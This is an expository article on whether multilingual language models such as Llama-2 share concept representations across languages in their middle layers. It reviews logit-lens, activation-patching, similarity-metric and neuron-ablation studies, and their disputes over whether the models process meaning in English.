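# Language-agnostic concept representations in the middle layers of multilingual language models

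## What happens to a word inside a multilingual language model

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of learned parameters. Developers can train it on ordinary text in each language, without a dictionary or matched translations, and much of what it learns in one language still carries over to others. The usual explanation is that the middle layers hold language-agnostic concept representations, which are internal states that depend more on a text's meaning than on its language. Researchers disagree about how strictly this holds, particularly for models trained mostly on English text.

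### From the prompt to the prediction

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, a prompt that starts with four French words and their Chinese translations: "vertu" with 德, "siège" with 座, "neige" with 雪, and "montagne" with 山. The fifth line contains "fleur" (flower) and the label 中文 ("Chinese"), and ends with an opening quotation mark for the model to continue from. The correct continuation is 花.

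Before the network computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 of them. Developers typically build such a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, so a string gets its own entry only if it is common in the sample. This favours English, which makes up 89.70% of Llama-2's training corpus, against 0.17% for German and 0.13% for Chinese. Words from a language with few entries of its own are split into pieces. In Wendler and colleagues' test set, 55% of the French words are single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. (The figure for Chinese is 100% because they chose only single-token Chinese words.) These are mostly common nouns, and rarer vocabulary is presumably split more often. When a word is split, no single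 position holds all of it at the start, so the early layers have to join the pieces before anything like a concept can appear.

Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, with 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The embedding is the starting point for the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that token position after a given layer. Every layer (there are 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest) adds an update to it:

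$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + f_j(\dots)$$

Here *j* is the layer number, $f_j$ is the layer's computation, and the dots stand for its inputs, which are the previous layer's hidden states at this position and every earlier one. The computation has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it entirely.

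In the example, the model makes its prediction at the position of the last quotation mark. The quotation mark itself has nothing to do with flowers, so attention has to bring in both the concept (from "fleur") and the language of the answer (from the label 中文 and the pattern of the earlier lines).

After the last layer *m*, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix *U* to get one score per vocabulary token, $z = U h^{(m)}$. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row of *U*. So every token has a direction in the residual stream, and 花 gets a high score when the hidden state points along the row for 花.

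The same arithmetic shows how a direction can represent a property. We can compute the component $v \cdot h$ of many hidden states *h* along a unit vector *v*. If this component is high for French text and low for Chinese text whatever the topic, *v* is a language direction. If it is high for "fleur", "flower" and 花 and low for words about mountains, *v* represents something like the concept of a flower. When the two directions are perpendicular, a layer can change one component without changing the other. In practice, models store more properties than they have dimensions, which Sawant and Krejčí describe as superposition, so a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

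### Four instruments

The simplest way to look for a shared representation is to run parallel sentences (translations of each other) through the model and compare their hidden states. One can measure the angle between two sentence vectors, or check whether the nearest French neighbour of an English sentence is its own translation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares two whole sets of sentences, with matrices *X* and *Y* that hold one sentence per row after subtraction of the averages:

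$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^T X\|_F^2}{\|X^T X\|_F \, \|Y^T Y\|_F}$$

Rotating one set of representations doesn't change its CKA with the other. A high CKA therefore means that the model arranges sentences from the two languages in a similar pattern, though possibly in different parts of the space. Neither kind of similarity score can establish that later layers use this resemblance.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden state of a middle layer, as if the later layers had added nothing. This gives a ranking of the tokens the model would predict from that state. Wendler and colleagues found that "flower" tends to outrank 花 in Llama-2's middle layers. The lens barely detects parts of the state that are mostly perpendicular to the token directions, even when later layers depend heavily on them. The method is also unreliable on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from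 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM, a multilingual model, the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is systematically biased towards certain tokens. Its token probabilities, averaged over many texts, differ from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

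Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a correction $A_j h + b_j$, trained separately for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This removes much of the bias, but for the fleur prompt it would also remove the evidence of English. The final prediction is Chinese, so training favors a correction that turns an English-looking state into a Chinese-looking readout. Wendler and colleagues therefore used the plain logit lens.

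Both lenses only read the internal state, whereas activation patching changes it (*PatchLens*, 2026). Suppose a researcher runs the prompt with "eau" (water) in place of "fleur" and saves the hidden state at the last position after layer 20. She then runs the original prompt, replaces the state at that same point with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from 花 to 水, the copied state was sufficient to carry the concept. What the test isolates depends on the pair of prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of it locates the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the landmark. They also warn that showing a state is sufficient does not show that it is necessary, or vice versa. Copying from a working run into a corrupted one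 tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. A successful patch at layer 20 also does not mean that layer 20 computed the concept, since the copied state includes everything the earlier layers computed. The result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address superposition. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, roughly $h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$ with nearly all the weights $a_k$ at zero. Each direction $d_k$, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. A feature that is active on mentions of flowers in French, English and Chinese is a candidate for a language-agnostic concept, but "flower" is a label that a person chose after looking at some of those inputs. Sawant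 and Krejčí point out that detecting information in a hidden state with a simpler probe does not explain how the model uses that information, and the same is true of SAEs. Testing how the model uses a feature requires altering the feature and observing the output.

### The three-stage hypothesis

In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the first layers convert text in any language into a shared representation, the middle layers work on meaning, and the last layers convert the result into words of one language. In Wendler and colleagues' version, the model first handles split words and assembles larger units, then works in an abstract "concept space", and finally maps the concept to a token of the target language, dropping whatever the next token does not require. They offer this as a conceptual model consistent with their measurements, which come mainly from Llama-2 on simple one-word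 tasks.

The hypothesis that the middle layers represent concepts in a form shared across languages is testable. It predicts that parallel sentences will be most alike somewhere in the middle layers, and that replacing the concept there can leave the language of the answer unchanged. Information about the required language must also reach the last layers, because a hidden state without it would give the model no basis for choosing 花 over "flower". Either the hidden state carries that information in a separate direction, or attention retrieves it in later layers from the label 中文 ("Chinese"). "Shared" therefore cannot simply mean that the middle layers contain no information about language.

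At least two rival descriptions fit some of the same facts. The model may in effect translate the input into English, process it there, and translate the result back, in which case the shared space is just English. Or each language may occupy its own region, with the regions merely having similar shapes. The second idea predates Llama-2, and early work on encoder models is directly relevant to it.

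### Encoder models before 2024

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is a 12-layer network trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. As an encoder, it takes in a whole sentence at once and fills in masked tokens, whereas Llama-2 continues a text from left to right. Researchers noticed that after further training on a task such as parsing in English alone, mBERT could do the task in other languages too. Many suspected that strings shared across languages, like "DNA" or "Paris", made this transfer possible.

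Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much shared vocabulary and shared parameters matter by training small 8-layer bilingual models on English plus French, Russian or Chinese. When the two languages shared no vocabulary, accuracy on a sentence-inference test in the second language fell by only 1.1 points on average. Giving each language its own embeddings and its own first six layers lowered accuracy by 29.6 points and left Russian and Chinese near chance. Shared parameters evidently matter far more than shared words. They also found that a rotation could roughly align BERT models trained separately on different languages. They guess that different languages produce similarly shaped representations anyway, and that a model with limited capacity overlaps them to save capacity.

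To find where in the network this happens, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, reset pairs of mBERT's layers to random values before training the model to parse English. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the score on English by 0.96 points and on other languages by 15.77. Resetting the top two layers made almost no difference to English and slightly improved the scores on other languages. The similarity between English and Russian representations, measured by CKA, rose to about 78% at layer 5 and then declined. They concluded that the lower layers align languages and the upper layers form a language-agnostic predictor. The evidence for calling the upper layers "language-agnostic" comes from the resetting experiment, since similarity is already falling in those layers. They also acknowledge an earlier study, on a harder inference task, that found no alignment.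 Because a parser has no output language, the parsing scores bear mainly on the first two stages and provide little evidence about the third.

Following an earlier suggestion, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, treated a sentence vector as the sum of a language-specific part and a language-neutral part. They estimated the language-specific part by averaging the vectors of many sentences in the language, then subtracted it. The rate at which a sentence's nearest neighbour among 3,000 candidates was its translation rose from 77.6% to 83.8%. The accuracy of a classifier choosing among 73 languages fell from 96.0% to 85.3%, so a good deal of language information survived the subtraction. Retrieval worked best at layer 8, three layers above the CKA peak of Muller and colleagues, as the two measures capture different things.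 The shared meaning was also coarse, since even after the subtraction, the distance between a sentence and its machine translation had practically no correlation with the quality of the translation (0.005 for mBERT). *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) similarly split the representations of single words into a language component and a meaning component, and removed the language component to get predictions in other languages from the model.

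Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) give the fullest geometric account from this period in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They studied XLM-R, another encoder, in 88 languages, and for each language found the subspace that contains most of the variation in its hidden states. After they subtracted each language's average hidden state, these subspaces nearly coincided. In layers 6 to 11, the typical difference between two languages' subspaces was comparable to a rotation of less than five degrees. The averages differed along what they call language-sensitive axes. When they shifted hidden states from one language's average to another's and projected them onto the second language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%.

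Other axes were language-neutral. Along some of them, nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate clusters regardless of language. Nothing in XLM-R's input marks parts of speech, so the model must have aligned these categories during training. Axes for a token's position in the text were also neutral, but this is weaker evidence of learned alignment because the input encodes position identically for every language. Both kinds of axis kept their role through the middle layers. These results come from a single model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, so they may overstate how similarly languages are represented in general. Chang and colleagues also qualify the word "shared", because hidden states from different languages do not strictly occupy one common subspace. The common part appears only after projection onto the right axes.

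## How inputs in different languages come together in the early and middle layers

### From word pieces to a word in context

The early layers first join the pieces of split words. Suppose a tokenizer splits the Russian word цветок (flower) into цвет and ок. The first piece is also a word meaning "colour", and it starts from the same embedding in both uses. In a left-to-right model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of цвет never receives information about ок. A representation of the whole word can first form at the position of ок, after attention has brought in information from цвет and the feed-forward network has processed the combination.

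A complete word can still be ambiguous. "Chat" means "cat" in French and "conversation" in English, and only the surrounding text shows which meaning applies. In *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state in five multilingual models. In all five, the hidden states held relatively little of this information in the early layers and most of it around the middle, which is consistent with the models using context gradually.

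Context also affects which language the model assigns to a string. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) collected 70 sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and tracked only the hidden states of the original words. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the added sentence changed these states much less in the first and last layers than in the layers between them.

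A Japanese question and its Dutch translation have almost no tokens in common, so the layers have to produce any similarity between their representations. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) ran 1,000 parallel questions in each of five languages through LLaMA3-8B and plotted the hidden state of each question's last token along the two directions of greatest variation. Each language had its own cluster in the first layers. The clusters merged towards the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, whereas Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the others even in the middle. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out nearly all of the hidden state's dimensions, and Tezuka and Inoue estimate that the states spread over more dimensions in the middle layers than at either end.

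### Measuring convergence

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A toy example shows how it can mislead. Let "dog" and "cat" be (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1) in English, and let "chien" and "chat" be (0, 4, 1) and (0, 4, −1) in French. The first two coordinates mark the language and the third distinguishes the animals. Every vector has length √17, so

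$$\cos(\text{dog},\text{cat}) = \frac{16-1}{17} \approx 0.88, \qquad \cos(\text{dog},\text{chien}) = \frac{1}{17} \approx 0.06$$

By this measure "dog" is far closer to "cat" than to its own translation. Mean-centring, which Libovický and colleagues applied to mBERT, subtracts each language's average, here (4, 0, 0) for English and (0, 4, 0) for French, so "dog" and "chien" both become (0, 0, 1). Subtracting a single average over both languages, (2, 2, 0), would instead turn the pair into (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1), with a cosine of −0.78.

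Real hidden states also tend to share a large common component, so almost any two of them point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B and 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B. We can imitate this in the toy example by giving all four words a fourth coordinate of 20. The cosine between "dog" and "chien" then rises from 0.06 to 0.962, but the cosine between "dog" and the French word for cat is now 0.957. A high similarity between translations therefore means very little by itself. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that Finnish sentences became more similar to their English translations in the middle layers, but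 their similarity to random English sentences followed the same pattern.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline of unrelated sentences at every layer:

$$\Delta^{(j)} = \underset{\text{parallel pairs}}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos\left(s^{(j)},t^{(j)}\right) \; - \underset{\text{unrelated pairs}}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos\left(s^{(j)},u^{(j)}\right)$$

Here *s* and *t* are the vectors of a sentence and its translation, *u* is the vector of an unrelated sentence in the translation's language, and *j* is the layer. This gap is more informative than the raw similarity, but anisotropy still affects it. In the toy example, adding the fourth coordinate shrinks the gap from 0.12 to 0.005, although nothing about the animals has changed. After mean-centring, the gap is 2 with or without that coordinate.

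A sentence has one hidden state per token, so researchers also have to choose how to reduce these to a single vector. Some take the last token's state, and others average over all tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses the average and describes the resulting cosine as robust even when languages differ a lot in tokenization. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) disputes this. The same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is particular to each token, so the component they share makes up more of the average, and the cosine depends partly on length. A baseline of unrelated sentences from the same two languages should remove some of this effect, since their token counts differ too.

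Tezuka and Inoue computed the gap between parallel and unrelated pairs for LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B. In all three models, the gap was small in the first layers, widest in the middle and small again near the end. They also listed each English sentence's five nearest neighbours among the English sentences, listed its translation's five nearest neighbours in the other language, and counted how many sentences appeared on both lists. This count is largely unaffected by any constant offset between languages, and it also peaked in the middle layers.

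Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through BLOOM-7b1 and compared the average activations of neurons inside the feed-forward networks, rather than the hidden states. Their semantic score is again the similarity of translations minus that of unrelated verses in different languages. Their language score is the similarity of unrelated verses in the same language minus that of unrelated verses in different languages. The semantic score was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last, while the language score showed the opposite pattern. Translations were more similar than unrelated verses even between Chinese and Arabic, which use different scripts. The Bible is unusually favourable for this test, since a model has probably seen many verses in many translations.

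### Neurons that move states into and out of the shared space

A similarity curve does not identify the parts of the network that bring the languages together. Tezuka and Inoue looked for them in the feed-forward networks, whose output at each layer is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i$$

Each neuron *i* has a fixed vector $w_i$, and its activation $\alpha_i$ determines how much of that vector it adds to the residual stream. A "transfer neuron" is one whose contribution pushes the hidden state towards a chosen target *c*. To score a neuron, they took the state *x* just before the feed-forward network, added only that neuron's contribution, and measured how much closer the state came to the target, averaged over many sentences:

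$$\mathrm{score}_i = \mathrm{mean}\left[\cos(x + \alpha_i w_i,\, c) - \cos(x,\, c)\right]$$

They ran the search separately for Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian. They searched layers 1 to 20 for Type-1 neurons, which should move a language into the shared space, using the average of English and other-language states at each layer as the target. They searched layers 21 to 32 for Type-2 neurons, which should move it out again, using the language's own average as the target. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of all neurons in the model, and tested them on sentences not used in the search.

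Type-1 neurons were common in the first and middle layers, while most Type-2 neurons were in the last layer. Many Type-1 neurons were shared across languages. 75% of the neurons on either the Dutch or the Italian Type-1 list were on both, as were 39% for Japanese and Dutch. The Type-2 lists overlapped less, at 51% and 23% for the same pairs, and Type-2 neurons were more likely to respond to one particular language.

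Tezuka and Inoue then switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. Without the Type-1 neurons, translations were hardly more similar than unrelated sentences, although some of the gap remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. They also tested LLaMA3-8B on short factual questions, using those on which the intact model scored above 0.5 in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer:

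| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

They conclude that Type-1 neurons are critical for reasoning because these neurons bring inputs into the shared space. The differences in loss between languages are a problem for this explanation. Japanese and Korean start far from English and have the most distance to cover, but they lose least, while Dutch and Italian start close and lose most. Mistral-7B shows the same order, with a loss of 0.05 for Korean and 0.21 for Italian.

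Alternatively, switching off these neurons may damage the model more generally. LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish in every language tested. Its average Italian state after layer 20 had a cosine of −0.15 with its normal value, so the intervention had replaced the state almost entirely. In Mistral-7B and Aya, the corresponding cosines stayed above 0.8, and the models' output was worse but mostly not gibberish. The scoring method may also favour neurons with a general role. Its target is an average without mean-centring, so it includes the large component that hidden states share. A neuron that supplies this component will score well whatever it does for any particular language. Measuring how much English answers suffer from the same intervention would help distinguish the two explanations.

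When Type-2 neurons were turned off, the representations of different languages separated later in the network. The output was often broken, but the model sometimes gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, such as English for an Italian prompt or Chinese for a Japanese one. The effect depended on which language's neurons were turned off. In LLaMA3-8B's last layer, the average hidden state for Japanese had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with its normal value when the Japanese Type-2 neurons were off, and between 0.52 and 0.78 when those of another language were off.

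Zeng and colleagues had earlier switched off neurons that contribute unusually strongly to the similarity between sentences of one language. These neurons are mostly in the first and last few layers. Switching off the Chinese neurons raised BLOOM-7b1's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 47% on Chinese and by at most 7% on eight other languages. The Arabic neurons were much less selective, since switching them off raised perplexity by 309% on Arabic but also by 47% to 109% on the other languages. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that one of the main functions of such language-specific neurons is to move states between spaces. Their method covers only feed-forward networks, so it doesn't measure how much attention contributes. It also uses English to define the shared space, so it cannot establish whether that space is English.

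### Studies that find languages apart

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found nearly the opposite curve. They used short descriptions of colours that people had written in ten languages, such as "dark green" and "verde oscuro". For each pair of languages, they took descriptions of the same colours and measured how closely the pattern of similarities among them matched between the two languages. Their score, called congruence, is a variant of CKA and equals 1 when the patterns are identical.

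| Model | Input | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Loyola and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 0.61–0.71 to 0.29–0.56, although two of the models start slightly below 0.61. In Gemma-2-9B, the representations of different languages are least alike in the middle layers, where the three-stage hypothesis predicts they will be most alike.

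Congruence can be high at the input even if the model has learned nothing about translation. "Dark green" and "light green" share a token, as do "verde oscuro" and "verde claro", so each language places its two greens together from the start, even if nothing connects "green" with "verde". A later decline in congruence also need not mean that translations have moved apart. Still, the result fits the hypothesis poorly. If the middle layers arranged colours by meaning in the same way for every language, congruence should rise there whatever its starting value, but it doesn't rise in any of the six models.

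Martins and Dunn measured how much information about a sentence's language remains at each layer. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the hidden states for each language, and compared every sentence with each average. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of Llama 3.2 1B, 98% to 99% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closest to the average of their own language. A classifier for about 200 languages had a similar average F1 score at every layer, between 0.88 and 0.91. They conclude that language remains the main organising factor throughout the model.

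That conclusion is compatible with a shared representation of meaning. In the toy example, all four words are closest to their own language's average, but the translations match exactly after mean-centring. Even if we shrink the language coordinates from 4 to 0.1, which gives "dog" and "chien" a raw cosine of 0.99, a simple classifier can still identify the language every time. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their results don't rule out language-agnostic conceptual information, and they propose describing layers as expressing language more or less strongly. Their claim that the model leans towards Spanish on ambiguous sentences is less secure. At layer 8, 77% of these sentences were still closest to the Portuguese average. At layer 16, 97% of those that followed a Portuguese sentence were closest to the French average, so the averages may not be a reliable reference for short news sentences.

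Basirat's study borrows three terms from research on bilingual people. "Coordinate" learners keep separate systems for their languages, "compound" learners have one common system, and "sub-coordinate" learners go through a dominant language. He used 1,000 parallel sentences in 21 languages and measured how much a token's hidden state reduces a classifier's uncertainty about the language:

$$I = 1 - \frac{H(\text{language} \mid \text{hidden state})}{H(\text{language} \mid \text{no input})}$$

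*H* is the classifier's remaining uncertainty, so *I* is 0 if the state doesn't help identify the language and 1 if it determines the language completely. In BLOOM and mGPT, which generate text from left to right, *I* rose with depth. In the encoders mBERT and XLM-R, it rose quickly, fell through the middle layers and recovered at the top. Basirat concludes that the left-to-right models mostly build separate spaces, with little sign of English as an intermediary, and that the encoders mix separate and shared spaces. His evidence about shared content comes only from parts of speech, which he names as a limitation. Separate regions for French nouns and Chinese nouns give no reason to expect separate representations of "flower".

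### Metric, token position or model

Differences between models cannot be the main reason why these studies disagree. Zeng and colleagues studied the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM and Basirat studied the 1.7-billion-parameter version, but they described its middle layers in opposite ways. The studies by Tezuka and Inoue and by Loyola and colleagues both used Mistral-7B and closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The choice of model does affect the size of the changes, as shown by the difference between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in the colour study.

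Token position could explain part of the conflict. Tezuka and Inoue used the last token, while Loyola and colleagues averaged over all tokens because they found the last one unstable. In Gemma-2-2B, the peak match between the model's arrangement of English colour terms and human colour perception was 0.20 with averaging and 0.03 with the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last token did slightly better. This check did not cover the comparison between languages. Zeng and colleagues also averaged and still found convergence, so averaging alone does not remove it. The type of text could also contribute, because a two-word colour name gives the model far less context than a full sentence.

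The strongest evidence that the choice of metric matters comes from Holmström and colleagues, who applied four measures to the same ten languages in 21 models and found that the measures disagreed. One measure, λ, is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. It was 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which had mostly English training data. But when they trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55 and OPT 0.41. They attribute λ's failure to reflect this difference to anisotropy, the concentration of variance in a few directions. Computing λ involves first reducing the hidden states to the directions with the most variance, which left only two dimensions in several models. Using probes, they found that much of the information about language was in the discarded directions. CKA, another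 of the measures, also gives most weight to directions with high variance. It stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 across all 21 models and was unrelated to the models' scores in other languages.

The measure that best predicted those scores was Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), with a rank correlation of 0.90. It counts how often a token's nearest neighbours in the full hidden state belong to other languages. In the toy example, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in the same language, so ILO would be 0, whereas CKA would be 1 because the animals are arranged the same way in both languages. The correlation suggests that overlap between English and another language, and not just a similar arrangement, helps a model transfer a skill from one to the other. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because Holmström and colleagues took ILO at its peak layer but averaged CKA over all layers.

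## Why the middle layers appear to work in English

If texts in many languages converge in the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English, they may be converging on English. Asking a model to translate a question into English before answering can improve the answer, so a model might have learned to do something similar internally. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". To their knowledge, nobody had yet tested the idea by experiment.

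### English before the target language

The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Chinese makes up only a tiny share of the training corpus, but its 2.6 billion tokens are enough for the model to do simple tasks in Chinese. Besides translation prompts like the one with "fleur", the experiments used repetition and cloze prompts. A repetition prompt shows four Chinese words, each written twice, and then a fifth word for the model to copy. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then asks for a missing word, such as the thing that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens".

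The logit lens returns tokens, and many tokens belong to more than one language, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token. At every layer, they could then read off the probabilities of both the Chinese word, such as 花, and its English translation, "flower". In German, French and Russian, where many words have several tokens, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They also discarded words that begin with the same token as their English translation, such as French "photographier", whose first token, "photo", could also begin "photograph". This left 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

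On the translation and cloze tasks, the probability curves had the same shape at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and later declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers. In translation, the probability of the word in the input language stayed at zero throughout. A model translating German into Chinese therefore gave a higher probability in its middle layers to an English word that wasn't in the prompt than to the German word it was translating.

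German, French and Russian showed the same order, with English first and the target language last. In most languages, English also came first on the repetition task, which only requires copying. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model must understand the prompt before it can recognise that the task is copying. Chinese was the exception, since the Chinese word's probability rose together with the English word's or faster. Wendler and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, because every Chinese word in the test has its own token. Their Estonian results do not fit this explanation well, because the Estonian word also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task, although only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token.

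A separate experiment on Mistral-7B gave results consistent with those for Llama-2. All of these measurements depend on assigning tokens to languages, which partly depends on the prompt. For example, 花 means "flower" in both Chinese and Japanese, and it counts as Chinese here only because of the label 中文. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the logit lens to models that reason in Japanese, distinguishes only between English and non-English tokens. It also describes the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

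### Token energy

The logit lens can give "flower" a probability near 1 even when that word accounts for very little of the hidden state. Wendler and colleagues examined the hidden states of the 70B model as points in its 8,192-dimensional space. After normalisation, every hidden state has a length of about 90, and the rows of the unembedding matrix have an average length of 1.52. A token's score is the product of the hidden state's length, the length of the token's row, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is roughly 137 times the cosine. If a hidden state has a cosine of only 0.1 with "flower" and 0 with the other 31,999 tokens, the score for "flower" is 13.7, and the softmax gives it a probability above 95%.

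Token energy measures how much of a hidden state does point towards the tokens:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|_2^2 \,/\, \|h\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\|_F^2} = \frac{v}{d}\,\frac{\|\hat{U}h\|_2^2}{\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\|_F^2}$$

Here *v* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *d* is the number of dimensions, and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row rescaled to length 1. Each entry of $\hat{U}h$ is the length of *h* times the cosine between *h* and one token, so the numerator of the first fraction is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and all tokens. The matrix $\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ contains the cosine of every token with every other token, so the denominator is the average squared cosine among the tokens. The second form follows because the squared length of a normalised state is *d*. An energy of 1 means the state is as close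 to the tokens as a typical token is.

A three-dimensional example illustrates the scale, using a vocabulary of two tokens, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The average squared cosine among them, counting each token with itself, is 0.5. The state (1, 0, 0) also has an average of 0.5, so its energy is 1. The state (0.2, 0, 0.98) has squared cosines of 0.04 and 0, which average 0.02. Dividing by 0.5 gives a squared energy of 0.04, so its energy is 0.2, or 20%, and 4% of its squared length lies in the plane of the tokens. The third coordinate doesn't affect the logit lens scores, so the first token still ranks above the second.

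In Llama-2-70B the token embeddings span all 8,192 dimensions, so no direction is completely invisible to the lens. But the embeddings are spread unevenly, and a quarter of their principal components (the directions of greatest variation) account for half of the variance. Energy can differ between states only because of this unevenness. If the tokens were spread equally over all dimensions, every state would have an energy of 1.

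For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the 14 bits in the first half of the model means that the lens's distribution is almost uniform there. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to a choice between roughly two to four equally likely tokens. The entropy drops after layer 40, but the energy hardly changes until layer 70. So during the English phase, the lens concentrates its probability on a few tokens even though most of the state does not align with the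 token vectors.

### Concepts near English, or a translation into English

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent concepts and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to tokens in other languages. They attribute this to the dominance of English in training. On this view, the readout is in English because the lens maps each concept to a token and the English token is the nearest, not because the model first translates into English and then works from the translation. The rest of the hidden state can hold the context, the target language and whatever else the later layers need.

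They illustrate the idea with a sphere that has one axis for language, one for a concept and one for everything else. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 花 is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so that English lies on the negative side of the language axis and has the larger concept component. The state (0, 0.2, 0.98) is neutral in language. Its dot product is 0.16 with "flower" and 0.12 with 花. After multiplication by 137, the difference is about 5.5, which makes "flower" roughly 240 times as probable as 花. A language component of only 0.03 in the direction of Chinese would reverse the ranking. A state with no language component can therefore produce an overwhelmingly English readout if English tokens lie slightly closer to the concepts.

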